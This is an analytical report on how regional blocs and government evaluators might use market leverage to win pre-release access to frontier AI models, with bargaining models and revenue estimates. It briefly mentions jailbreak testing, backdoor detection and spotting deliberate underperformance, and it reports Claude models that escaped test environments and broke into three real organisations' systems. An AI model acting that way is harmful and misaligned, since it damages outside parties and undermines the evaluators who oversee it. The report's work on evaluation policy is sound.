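# Market leverage and access to frontier AI models for regional evaluators

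## What outside evaluators need from a model developer

Several governments run public bodies that test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. To test most leading models, these bodies need the developer's permission. The American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, in 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its tests of the model six days later, in April, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The European Union, a far larger market than Britain, could confirm only in September that its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing a Mythos model, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after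 Anthropic grants access* (2026). Since the larger market was not first, it is an open question whether countries that pool their markets can win access that none of them could win alone, or whether access depends on something else.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) include models up to one year behind the state of the art, so a model can leave the category without changing. The *developer* is the company that trains a model and decides who may use it. An *evaluator* is a body outside that company that tests the model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and a *regional evaluator* does this for several countries. Examples of regional evaluators are ENISA and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

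RUSI (2026), the British defence think tank, distinguishes the model from the system built around it. The model is the trained neural network, including its weights (the numbers set during training). The system adds a user interface, data feeds and safety filters. Customers use the system, but an evaluator looking for dangerous abilities mostly wants to know about the model.

### Four levels of access

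*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) surveys what developers had given outside testers and sorts it by how far a tester can see into the model. Ordinary paid use requires the developer to hand over the least. Use with reduced safeguards requires more, followed by a view of the model's reasoning and the company's internal documents. Access to the weights or source code requires the most.

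Ordinary paid use means an account, or a subscription to the API, the interface through which a customer's software sends queries to the model. The evaluator tests the same product every customer gets, and can see which requests it refuses and whether known tricks for getting around the refusals ("jailbreaks") still work. The developer takes on almost no risk, since it already sells the same thing to strangers. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had no more access than this at the end of 2025.

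Developers protect their models mainly by training them to refuse harmful requests and by screening inputs and outputs with separate programs called classifiers. To reduce these safeguards for an evaluator, a developer can provide either a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the refusal training, or permission to switch the classifiers off. If the model then fails a task, the failure is much better evidence that it lacks the ability. The evaluator can also measure how much protection the safeguards give by running the same test with and without them.

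A helpful-only model will also help with a real cyberattack, and every new group of testers holds credentials that someone could steal or abuse. In April 2026, outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview, a restricted model, partly because one of them worked for a contractor of Anthropic, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Fortune (2026). They guessed the model's online location from leaked information about the company's past practice. They did not use the model for cyberattacks, and the breach involved a contractor rather than an evaluator. Still, a developer deciding whether to admit another foreign agency is likely to consider this case.

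Evaluators also need reasoning traces and internal documents. Current models write out intermediate reasoning, the "chain of thought", before they answer, and developers often hide the raw text from customers. An evaluator who can read it can better distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that is refusing or underperforming. Internal documents let the evaluator check the company's safety claims, see what its own tests missed and design new tests to fill those gaps.

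The amount developers share with evaluators varies widely. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. AISI got far more for its work on biological misuse. OpenAI says it provided unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only models, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse, and it switched off some protections so that the testers could probe others one at a time. Such material would help attackers if it leaked. It also contains trade secrets, above all the make-up of the training data, and an evaluator who works with several developers may unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

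The highest level of access includes the model's weights and source code, but evaluators can also learn from partial access. With log-probabilities, the model's scores for each possible next word, they can estimate how often it would produce a given answer without sampling it thousands of times. With fine-tuning, or further training on their own data, they can draw out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. Full "white-box" access also lets them observe and alter the model's internal activity while it runs. This is the best way to find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. Source code would show how the tools and control software around the model work, and changes there can alter performance substantially even when the model stays the same.

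White-box access is by far the most dangerous level for the developer. Researchers have worked out details of a model's size and architecture from log-probabilities alone. Anyone who copies the weights has the product itself and can run it without the company's filters. Charnock and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They argue that evaluators could work through a special API or on the company's premises without the weights leaving its servers. Anthropic and AISI have tried a related idea, secure enclaves (isolated hardware that hides each side's secrets from the other), but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials covered only small systems outside commercial use.

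Evaluators don't have to negotiate access to open-weight models, because the developers publish the weights for anyone to download. In October 2026 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, was running Chinese models on its own secure computers and had not asked their developers for special access or a licence, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*. This gave it the deepest kind of model access. But the strongest models are closed. In July the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* judged the best Chinese models unlikely to match Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, in the near term.

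One level of access cannot substitute for another. A complete set of internal documents will not reveal a backdoor that only white-box tools can find, and a week of access to the weights is of little use to a team that has no time to build the tests. Developers also don't have to grant the levels in order. A company that guards its training data closely might allow deeper testing of the model but share almost no documents.

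### The price of letting someone in

Brundage and colleagues give rough estimates, with very high uncertainty, of what audits would cost: $300,000 to $600,000 for a few weeks to a few months with API access and some internal information, $1 million or more for a deeper audit lasting many months, and several million a year for continuous access with specialised checks. These sums are small for a frontier company, but its engineers' time is scarcer. Someone has to build the special interface, redact documents, watch the logs and answer the evaluator's questions, often in the same weeks in which the company is preparing a launch.

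Developers also benefit from outside evaluation. Evaluators find holes in safeguards, and their results reassure customers and governments more than the company's word does. Charnock and colleagues point out that companies often submit to outside assessment when no law requires it, and suggest that the benefits might therefore outweigh the costs. This inference holds for the evaluators companies have chosen and the access they have agreed to give, but it is much weaker for other evaluators. A developer that already has a competent government tester gains less from adding another, but the new tester adds as much risk of a leak and takes as much staff time as the first. The developer therefore has a reason to ration access even when it doesn't object to testing.

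### Timing

Evaluators can do more with access before release, when a bad result can still change the product, than with the same access afterwards. Anthropic has said that government researchers tested its systems at several stages of development and that it changed its defences in response. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* observes that a later review can still uncover problems but misses the period when the developer can fix safeguards before launch. After release, an evaluator can usefully warn people who run vulnerable software, but by then attackers may have the model too.

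Evaluators also need enough time with the model. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code for developers that accompanies the AI Act, treats 20 business days as the appropriate minimum for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. That is enough time to run existing tests and try the obvious attacks, but rarely enough to write new tests, repair the ones that break and run everything again.

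A month of testing can also delay the developer's launch. The company may keep changing the model during that month, so that the version it releases differs from the one the evaluator tested.

Access to one model does not carry over to the next, so an evaluator has to secure it again for each release. Anthropic left AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time when it released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

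### Why paid use is not enough

Almost any country can buy a subscription, which is enough for some purposes. A regulator that wants to know how a chatbot answers its citizens in their own language should test the product those citizens use. A dangerous-capability test, however, is meant to estimate how much harm a determined person could do with the model if its safeguards failed.

If an evaluator gets a working attack from a model through an ordinary paid account, that settles whether the model can produce one. If the model refuses, the evaluator learns that the safeguards stopped this tester on this occasion, but learns very little about the underlying model.

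Evaluators also have difficulty repeating tests enough times. If a model succeeds at an attack in one attempt out of twenty, an evaluator who runs the test $n$ times has a $0.95^n$ chance of never seeing it succeed. That chance is about 60 percent for ten runs, so the evaluator would more likely than not report that the model cannot carry out the attack. For a hundred runs, it is below 1 percent. But long tests are expensive, and developers cap how fast a customer can send queries. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI reports allowing the model up to 100 million tokens (word fragments) for each attempt at a simulated network attack. A hundred such attempts could take a very long time under an ordinary customer's limits.

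An evaluator that pays for access as a customer cannot be sure what it has tested. Developers adjust filters, hidden instructions and the routing of queries between models after launch, so a result can go out of date within days. Some models are never sold, and a company may use its strongest model internally for months while customers have no access to it.

Under a trusted-access release, evaluators cannot buy even a subscription. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations. Politico then asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about their contact with the company. Only Germany's BSI said it had opened talks, and it could not test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. These agencies had money, but it could not get them access.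 Such a release also weakens a government's most obvious threat, which is to block sales, because the model is not on sale in its territory. The government would have to threaten the company's other products instead.

Joining such a programme is also different from being an evaluator. ENISA can use Mythos 5 only for defensive purposes, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. That condition suits an agency looking for flaws in European software, but it may be less suitable for one that wants to measure how much damage the model could do.

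### Who can say no

A developer can refuse an outside evaluator access without giving a reason, unless a law such as the AI Act applies. Since August 2026, that act has let the Commission demand access. When a developer agrees to give access, it usually signs a one-off contract whose terms stay private, which makes it hard for the next evaluator to ask for the same terms.

A developer's home government can block access that the developer has agreed to give. Most of the leading developers are American, and export controls may restrict what foreign nationals can see. In June 2026, when ENISA already had an offer of access, a US directive barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and a more restricted related model, Fable 5. Anthropic switched both off worldwide until the government relented at the end of the month, Techzine reports. No EU offer to Anthropic would have kept the models available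 at the time.

The evaluator can also delay access, usually because it lacks a secure place to work. Pisonero Hernández reported in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that, after Anthropic made its offer, the talks turned to guaranteeing secure access at the European end. Security here includes containing the model as well as keeping thieves out. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that reached the internet during tests involving outside environments and broke into the systems of three real organisations. An evaluator may also dislike the terms. According to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, one point under negotiation was how far Anthropic could see into EU systems.

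A threat to a company's sales can affect the first of these refusals. It can influence the home government only indirectly, if the company decides to lobby for the evaluator, and it doesn't help an agency that has nowhere safe to run the model.

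## When pooling markets improves a bargain

A developer that faces a threat to its sales has to compare two losses. If it refuses access, governments may bar its product from their markets (an *exclusion threat*). If it agrees, it bears the cost of letting the evaluator in. Call the revenue at stake in each state $R_i$, the cost of granting access $C$, and the chance that the governments carry out the threat, as the developer estimates it, $q$. A developer that cares only about money grants access if

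$$q \times \sum_i R_i \ge C$$

Strictly, $R_i$ should be lost profit, since a developer that leaves a market also stops paying to serve it. $C$ covers staff time, the risk of leaks and possible delays to a launch, minus what the developer gains from the tests. If the gains are larger, $C$ is negative and the developer grants access without any threat.

Suppose each of ten states is worth 3 to the developer, in some unit of money, and granting access would cost the developer 12. No state can win access alone, even if the developer is certain of a ban, because 3 is less than 12. If the states form a *bloc*, a group of states that negotiates or legislates together, they put 30 at stake, and the developer grants access if it is certain of a ban. If it puts the chance of a ban at 0.3, its expected loss is 9 and it refuses. The bloc wins access only if the developer puts that chance above 12/30,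 or 0.4.

Pooling helps here because the states combine their revenue while the developer pays for access only once. If each of the ten states insists on its own evaluator, at a cost of 12 each, the developer would spend 120 to protect 30 in revenue, the same ratio as when each state bargained alone. The actual cost probably lies between 12 and 120, since a developer can reuse a testing interface and a set of redacted documents. Suppose it spends 10 once and 2 on each evaluator. Ten evaluators then cost 30, so the bloc succeeds only if the developer is certain of the ban. One shared evaluator would still cost 12. States that pool their markets but keep separate evaluators therefore give up much of the gain from pooling.

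$C$ also depends on whether other governments will demand the same terms once the bloc has them. If one will, and serving it costs as much as serving the bloc, $C$ rises to 24 and the threshold to 0.8. With two such governments, $C$ is 36, and even a certain ban is not enough to win access. This gives developers a reason to keep their access contracts private. $C$ is lower if a developer has already built its interface for someone else. Adding another evaluator then costs it only 2, so a single state worth 3 can win access alone as long as the developer thinks a ban is at least two-thirds likely.

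This argument assumes that the developer is free to accept the deal. If a third party vetoes it, as the US government did in June 2026, no amount of revenue will secure access.

### Outside options

The inequality treats access as something a developer either grants or refuses, but most negotiations are about terms, such as how long the tests last and who pays for the secure room. Economists usually analyse such talks with the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash derived in 1950. It starts from each side's *outside option*, meaning what that side has if there is no agreement. As Schmal (2023), in *Downstream Profit Effects of Horizontal Mergers*, sets it out for two parties, they choose the agreement that maximises

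$$(\pi_D - d_D)^{\lambda} \times (\pi_B - d_B)^{1-\lambda}$$

Here $\pi_D$ and $\pi_B$ are the payoffs of the developer and the bloc, $d_D$ and $d_B$ are their outside options, and $\lambda$ is the developer's bargaining weight. If the weights are equal and the parties can pay each other money, each side gets its outside option plus half of the total gain from the agreement. A party can therefore do better by improving its own outside option or by worsening the other side's.

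Exclusion worsens the outside options of both sides, because the developer loses revenue and people and firms in the bloc lose a product they use. In the ten-state example, the developer earns 30 in revenue and providing access costs it 12. We can assume that access is worth 20 to the governments and that the product is worth 10 to its users beyond what they pay for it. Without a threat, failed talks leave the developer with 30 and the bloc with 10. Access would add 8 (20 minus 12), which they split equally, so the bloc pays the developer 16. If failed talks mean certain exclusion, both sides fall back to zero. They then split the full 48 equally, and the bloc pays only 6, which is 10 less than it would pay without the threat.

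Now suppose the product is worth 50 to its users. If the bloc makes the same threat of exclusion, it ends up paying 26, more than it would have paid without the threat. If the product is worth 30 to its users, exclusion would cost both sides the same, so the threat neither helps nor hurts the bloc.

Pooling markets does not change this balance by itself. Ten identical states acting together can do ten times as much damage to the developer as one can, but they would also disappoint ten times as many users.

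### Joint bargaining in the formal literature

In 1977 the game theorist John Harsanyi pointed out that a person can be worse off bargaining in a coalition than alone, which became known as the joint-bargaining paradox. Suppose three parties must all agree before they can divide 90. With equal weights, each gets 30. If two of them merge and the bargaining solution counts them as one party, the outsider gets 45 and the merged parties get 22.5 each.

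Joining can leave two players worse off, possibly because they exchange two "rights to talk" for one. *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) interprets this as the right to make proposals, and models a negotiation in which a coalition's chance of proposing grows with its number of members. In one three-player example, two players can each expect about 1.135 if they bargain separately, 1.125 if they join and share one right to talk, and 1.167 if they join and keep both.

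The paradox arises most clearly in "pure bargaining", where nothing happens unless everyone agrees. States facing a developer are usually not in that position, since the developer can sign with one and ignore the rest. Chae and Heidhues find in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox* that parties can gain by joining forces outside pure bargaining. Harsanyi's warning applies better to talks in which the developer, its home government and several other states must all sign the same document. Two states that merge their delegations in such talks could end up worse off.

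A closer match from labour economics is *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation* (Horn and Wolinsky, 1988), which models a firm that must reach agreements with two groups of workers, who first decide whether to organise together. They form one union if they are substitutes in production and two if they are complements. To see why, suppose the firm earns 10 with both groups at work and nothing with neither, and each negotiation splits the earnings at stake equally. If the groups are substitutes, and the firm still earns 8 with one of them at work, each group bargaining separately can threaten a loss of only 2 and gets 1. A joint union can threaten a loss of 10 and gets 5. If the groups are complements, and the firm earns only 2 with one of them at work, each can threaten a loss of 8. Separate unions then get 4 each, while a joint union would get only 5 in total.

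Like these workers, states supply something the developer needs, which is permission to sell. They are substitutes if the developer can easily lose any one of them but not all of them, as might be the case if it needs a base in the region but doesn't mind which country hosts it. They are complements if its large customers want one product that works in every member state, because then a ban in one country endangers contracts in the others. If the markets are independent, as in the example of ten states worth 3 each, the joint threat equals the sum of the separate ones, and any advantage from pooling must come from sharing the cost of access.

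*Bilateral Monopolies and Incentives for Merger* (Horn and Wolinsky, 1988) shows that firms that buy from the same supplier and compete with each other can do worse by merging. In Schmal's example, two shops buy from one supplier and sell the same good. If they bargain separately, they pay the supplier 1/6 per unit and earn about 0.154 between them. If they merge, they pay 1/4 and earn about 0.141, even though they now have a monopoly. A shop that pays a higher price loses customers to its rival, so separate shops resist price rises harder than a merged firm, which keeps those customers. This model fits evaluators poorly because they don't compete for customers or buy access by the unit. Schmal also shows that von Ungern-Sternberg (1996) reached the opposite conclusion from different assumptions about how the shops behave.

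Chipty and Snyder (1999), in *The Role Of Firm Size In Bilateral Bargaining*, give a test that carries over better, because it turns on the supplier's costs. Let $V$ be the supplier's surplus, before payments from buyers, when it serves everyone. Let $V_{-A}$, $V_{-B}$ and $V_{-AB}$ be the same surplus without buyer A, without buyer B and without both. A merger of A and B improves their bargaining position if

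$$V_{-A} + V_{-B} - V - V_{-AB} > 0$$

Merging improves the buyers' bargaining position if the supplier's surplus function is concave, which it is when each additional buyer costs more to serve than the last. If the function is convex, merging makes their position worse.

Whether two states gain by bargaining jointly can depend on the developer's costs. Suppose each state values access at 20, and bargaining splits any surplus equally between the developer and the other side. If the developer is short of engineers, the first evaluator might cost it 2 and the second another 10. In separate talks, each state negotiates as if the other already had a deal, so each bargains over 20 minus 10 and keeps 5, for a total of 10. Jointly, they bargain over 40 minus 12 and keep 14. Now suppose the developer instead has a fixed cost of 10, plus 2 per evaluator. In separate talks, each state bargains over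 20 minus 2 and keeps 9, for a total of 18. Jointly, they must also cover the fixed cost, so they bargain over 40 minus 14 and keep only 13.

The second case seems to contradict the example of the ten states, where a shared fixed cost was the reason to pool. The cases differ because Chipty and Snyder assume that every other negotiation succeeds, so the fixed cost is already covered, while the ten states start with no agreements and none can cover it alone. Pooling is therefore most useful to evaluators a developer has never worked with, and less useful once the developer has built its testing arrangements for others.

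Evidence from ordinary markets is mixed. Chipty and Snyder estimated a convex surplus function for suppliers of cable television programmes in the United States, and concluded that cable operators merge to become more efficient rather than to bargain better. Doudchenko and Yurukoglu (2016) later estimated that large television distributors such as Comcast negotiate fees about 25 percent lower than smaller ones do. Craig, Grennan and Swanson found in *Mergers and Marginal Costs* that acquired hospitals saved 1.9 percent on supplies after a merger, while their acquirers had no significant savings.

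Size may also change how well a party bargains. Chipty and Snyder assume that buyer and seller split the gains equally whatever the buyer's size. Adilov and Alexander (2002), in *Asymmetric Bargaining Power and Pivotal Buyers*, drop that assumption and show that a merger can help buyers even if the supplier's surplus is convex. In their example, three buyers value a product at 80, 56 and 40 and pay 16, 36 and 28 respectively. The buyer who values it most pays least because it keeps a larger share of the gains. They suggest that a merged buyer might know more about other contracts, keep the better of two negotiating teams, or be more patient. The first two apply directly to governments. Access contracts are mostly secret, so members that compare theirs learn what a developer has already conceded. Few small states have even one team that knows how to negotiate model access.

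Attitudes to risk give buyers another reason to join forces, one that doesn't depend on costs. *Buyers' Alliances for Bargaining Power* (Chae and Heidhues, 2003) models buyers in two unconnected markets, each with its own supplier. Under certain conditions, risk-averse buyers gain from an alliance because they share the loss if one negotiation fails, and can therefore hold out longer. The alliance negotiates with two suppliers, so the model fits a bloc negotiating with several developers at once better than one that depends on a single company.

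### When governments would carry out the threat

So far $q$ has been a given number, but a developer will estimate it by asking what the governments would gain from a ban. Once the developer has refused, a ban immediately deprives the governments' own users of the product and brings the governments nothing unless the developer changes its mind.

If access is still worth 20 to the bloc and a ban costs users 10, the ban is better than giving in only if it raises the chance of access by more than 50 percentage points. A ban that costs users 50 is never worthwhile for one model. It may be worthwhile if the bloc expects to seek access to later releases, because a government that has carried out a threat is easier to believe the next time. If a successful ban now would secure access to five releases worth 20 each, a cost of 50 is justified when the ban raises the chance of success by more than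 50 percentage points. However, the developer may doubt that the next government would be as firm, which would make the reputation worth less.

The economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed a rule in 1930 for which side should yield, and Chae and Heidhues build on it in *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*. Each side has a maximum risk of breakdown it would accept to insist on its own position, and the side with the lower maximum must concede. In the example, the developer earns 30 if it gets its way, 18 if it concedes and nothing if talks collapse, so its maximum is 12/30, the threshold of 0.4 from the start of the section. If the product is worth 10 to the bloc's users, the bloc's maximum is 20/30 and the developer yields. If the product is worth 50 to them, the bloc's maximum drops to 20/70, or about 0.29, and the bloc yields.

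If users can switch to another company's model of similar quality, a ban does them little harm, while the excluded developer still loses all its sales there. The threat of exclusion is therefore most credible against a developer whose product is easy to replace. But evaluators most want to test models that have no equal, and users would miss those most. Governments can reduce the harm by, for example, barring a product only from public contracts, but this also puts less of the developer's revenue at stake.

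Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, distinguish a disagreement payoff, which a party gets from inaction, from an outside option, which takes a deliberate step to exercise, such as accepting another job. They cite experimental work by Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), who argued that a threat to walk away is credible only if walking away pays more than the deal on offer. In the Nash example with users' benefits of 10, the bloc would have 14 without any threat and nothing after a ban, so on that view the developer could ignore the threat of a ban and keep charging 16.

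A law can change what happens if the government does nothing. Without one, the product stays on sale, and banning it takes a new and probably unpopular decision. If a law makes access a condition of sale, the product is illegal until the developer complies, and the government has to decide to exempt it. This raises $q$ without enlarging the market, though $q$ need not reach 1 because officials still have to enforce the law.

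Credibility also mattered in a laboratory experiment by Lu and Stancsics (2024), *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining*, in which three players, one of them a monopolist, negotiated freely over a surplus. Players with more bargaining power earned more only when the group could credibly leave one of the non-monopolists out. Even then the payoffs were more equal than theory predicted, apparently because the players cared about fairness. The results are at best a rough guide to how companies and ministries behave.

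### Keeping the members together

If the ban is certain to follow a refusal, four of the ten states are enough to make the developer grant access, since four times 3 is 12. To defeat the bloc, the developer has to persuade seven states to leave. It might offer each a data centre, cheap subscriptions for its ministries or early access for its national agency in exchange for keeping its market open. If the remaining three then drop their threat because it can no longer succeed, the developer comes out ahead as long as the seven side deals cost it less than 12 in total, or about 1.7 each.

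A doubtful threat makes the bloc much easier to break. If $q$ is 0.5, eight members have to stay, so three side deals are enough to break it. The developer can then spend almost 4 on each deal, which is more than a member's whole market is worth to the developer. A bloc is safer if its members cannot open their markets individually, for example because a shared law binds them all.

Members may also leave without being paid to. If the developer repairs a dangerous flaw that the bloc's evaluator has found, users everywhere benefit, including those in countries that never risked a ban. A state may therefore prefer to let others make the threat. Vohra and Ray analyse this kind of free riding with three countries that can each spend money on reducing pollution. If the countries are identical, full cooperation gives each about 3.46. A country that leaves while the other two continue gets about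 3.50, roughly one percent more, because it benefits from their spending and spends less itself. The other two continue because they get about 2.89 each by cooperating and only 2.67 if cooperation collapses. Each country can foresee this, so each is tempted to be the one that leaves, and full cooperation fails.

It is easier to exclude free riders from the benefits of access than from clean air. A bloc can give only its members confidential test results, warnings about unpatched software and jobs at the evaluator, but if a developer makes its model safer, users outside the bloc benefit too. Free riding should therefore be a smaller problem for a bloc that wants information to defend its own networks than for one that mainly wants developers to fix their products.

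A bloc also has to agree on what it wants before it can make a threat. One member may care about cyberattacks, another about how the model performs in its language, and a third about investment. Including every request is the easiest way to get all members to sign, but it raises $C$. If each of the ten states adds a demand that costs the developer 2, $C$ rises from 12 to 32 and the bloc fails even if a ban is certain to follow a refusal. Slow internal talks can also hurt the bloc, because the developer may release the model in the meantime.

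A requirement that all members agree can nevertheless strengthen a bloc's hand. Konrad and Cusack (2013), in *Hanging Together or Being Hung Separately*, model an outsider that offers something separately useful to each of two governments, names a price and does not know how much either would pay. Each government's valuation lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If the governments can veto each other's deals, the outsider risks losing both sales whenever one price is too high, so it asks for less. Their formulas give these results when the two valuations are independent:

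| How the governments negotiate | Price asked of each | Chance that a given government gets a deal | Expected gain per government | Total gain, including the outsider's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 0.50 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| Together, each with a veto | 0.33 | 44% | 0.148 | 0.59 |
| Together, with side payments | 0.41 | 67% | 0.137 | 0.82 |

Vetoes give the governments the best terms on average, but also make negotiations fail more often. If the governments can compensate each other, they pay somewhat more and reach agreement much more often. For an evaluator that needs to see a model before a fixed launch date, the higher chance of a deal may be worth the worse terms. Konrad and Cusack note that explicit side payments are rare in the EU, although members can compensate each other when they negotiate its long-term budget.

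The model assumes that the outsider loses nothing by making a deal, so it will sell at any positive price. This assumption fits a developer that is willing to give access and is negotiating over security rules or fees, but not one that would rather keep evaluators out. The advantage of vetoes also depends on members valuing access differently. If both governments always value access equally, neither blocks a deal that the other would accept, and the outsider asks for the same price as if it were dealing with each alone.

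## How much regional markets weigh in release decisions

About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to a short item on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney about the company's IPO prospectus (东方财富网, *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场*, 2026). Total revenue that year was $4.585 billion (Rijo, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, 2026), so foreign customers accounted for about $1.5 billion. Any bloc of foreign governments could have threatened only part of that, because no bloc includes all of them.

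The one-third figure does not separate Europe from Asia or Africa. The table gives a rough split by economic output, leaving out China and Russia, where Anthropic does not sell its models. It covers January to September 2026, when revenue reached $33.242 billion according to the research firm Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, and assumes that the foreign share was still a third.

| Territory | Population, millions | GDP, $ trillion | Share of Anthropic's revenue (estimate) | Revenue, January to September 2026 (estimate) |
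|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 340 | 29.2 | 67% | $22 billion |
| European Union | 450 | 19.4 | 10.6% | $3.5 billion |
| ASEAN | 690 | 4.0 | 2.2% | $0.7 billion |
| United Kingdom | 69 | 3.6 | 2.0% | $0.7 billion |
| African Union | 1,500 | 2.8 | 1.5% | $0.5 billion |
| Singapore (also in ASEAN) | 6 | 0.5 | 0.3% | $0.1 billion |

Population and GDP figures are for 2024, rounded, and in line with World Bank and IMF data. On these estimates, the EU could threaten about five times as much revenue as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and seven times as much as the African Union, which has more than three times the EU's population. All of ASEAN is worth about as much to Anthropic as Britain is.

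Economic output seems to be a fair guide to where people use the models. The September 2025 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks how people use its model Claude, divided each country's share of use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means the two shares match. Singapore scored 4.6, the United States 3.6, Indonesia 0.36 and Nigeria 0.2. Across countries, 1 percent more GDP per head went with about 0.7 percent more use per head, so use differs less than income between rich and poor countries.

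The best public figure for OpenAI's user base in Europe comes from a disclosure that EU law requires of large online services. The company reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature over the six months to September 2025. Shortly afterwards, it announced 800 million weekly ChatGPT users worldwide. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that roughly a seventh of ChatGPT's users were in the EU.

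Revenue is probably more concentrated in rich countries than use is. Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers, each spending at least $100,000 a year, supplied 74 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026. Few African companies can spend that much on one supplier, so the table probably overstates Africa's share. The share is also uncertain because 东方财富网 reports that about 47 percent of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google. A Kenyan firm that buys Claude through an American cloud company may not appear in the accounts as a Kenyan customer.

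### What a ban would cost the developer

A developer banned from a territory would lose its profit there, which is less than its revenue. According to Sacra, Anthropic spent about 58 cents on computing for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If it could save all of that spending by leaving a market, it would lose about 42 cents of profit on each dollar of sales there. The real loss is probably higher, because some of the computing is used to train new models and would continue.

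Sacra estimates Anthropic's annualized revenue at $80 billion as of October 2026. Singapore accounts for an estimated $240 million or so of that, or $100 million in profit. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit's direct costs are at most a few million dollars a year. If providing access costs Anthropic $5 million, a 5 percent chance of being excluded from Singapore alone for a year should be enough to persuade it to do so. By this measure, very few countries would need to join a bloc to obtain access.

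Delay is far more expensive than staff time. Suppose a new model would raise the developer's revenue by 5 percent, and testing holds up its worldwide launch by four weeks, roughly the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice. The developer loses $4/52$ of 5 percent, or about 0.38 percent of a year's revenue. If a government threatens a year's ban on all the developer's products, and its territory supplies a share $s$ of revenue, the developer accepts the delay when

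$$q \ge \frac{0.0038}{s}$$

where $q$ is again the chance that the government carries out the threat. The profit margin drops out because it applies to both sides. The threshold is about 4 percent for the EU, 18 percent for ASEAN and 25 percent for the African Union. Singapore alone could not win the delay even with a certain ban, which would cost the developer only 0.3 percent of its revenue.

The EU's advantage shrinks if a ban covers only the new model, because the developer keeps selling its older models in the bloc and loses only the 5 percent that the new one would have added there. The threshold for the EU rises to about 73 percent, and neither ASEAN nor the African Union can win. A threat against the developer's whole business in the bloc is much stronger, but less believable because carrying it out would hurt the bloc's own users more.

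A developer can also meet a demand for testing before release more cheaply by launching on time everywhere else and four weeks later in the bloc. In the EU's case, the delay would cost about 0.04 percent of annual revenue. The bloc's evaluator would see the model before local customers do, but would lose most of the advantages of early testing because the model would already be on sale elsewhere.

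### What current sales leave out

Sales figures in this industry go out of date quickly. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $386 million in 2024, according to Rijo. Based on the shares in the table, EU sales would have been about $41 million in 2024, $490 million in 2025 and $3.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so a developer that judged the EU by its 2024 sales would have greatly undervalued it. But a bloc gains bargaining power over launch dates only if its share of sales rises, because when all markets grow together, the cost of delaying a launch grows at the same rate. Africa has the best long-term prospects of increasing its share, since the United Nations expects its population to reach about 2.5 billion by 2050, but a company that replaces its leading model every few months is unlikely to give much weight to customers it may have in 2050.

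A shortage of computing capacity weakens any government's threat to block sales. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, quotes the company's expectation that demand for advanced AI will be "limited principally by the availability of compute". A developer that already sells all its capacity can shift a lost market's share to other customers, and may lose very little. But Anthropic must pay about 80 percent of the $518 billion in computing commitments that Almazora describes whether or not it uses the capacity, so if demand weakened and left machines idle, it would lose nearly the full value of each cancelled sale. Governments therefore have more leverage when demand is weak, although they most want to test models when abilities and sales are rising fast.

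The same shortage gives leverage to countries with land and electricity for data centres. A data centre in Malaysia can serve customers across Asia, so the government's control over it can affect much more than local sales. The developer depends most on the host country once it has built a data centre it cannot move, but it knows this beforehand and can ask for legal guarantees or build elsewhere. A government that wants access for its evaluator would do better to ask before construction starts.

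Some governments are also investors. Sacra reports that GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund, co-led a $30 billion investment round in Anthropic in February 2026. Temasek, also owned by Singapore's government, took part, and the Qatar Investment Authority had joined an earlier round. These stakes are large for countries with small markets, but they bring little control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and an independent trust can elect most of the board. Investors could refuse to contribute to the next round, but Anthropic had about $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit in September 2026. Personal contacts made through these investments may have helped Singapore reach its agreements with developers, but its funds could not have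 used their votes to force those agreements.

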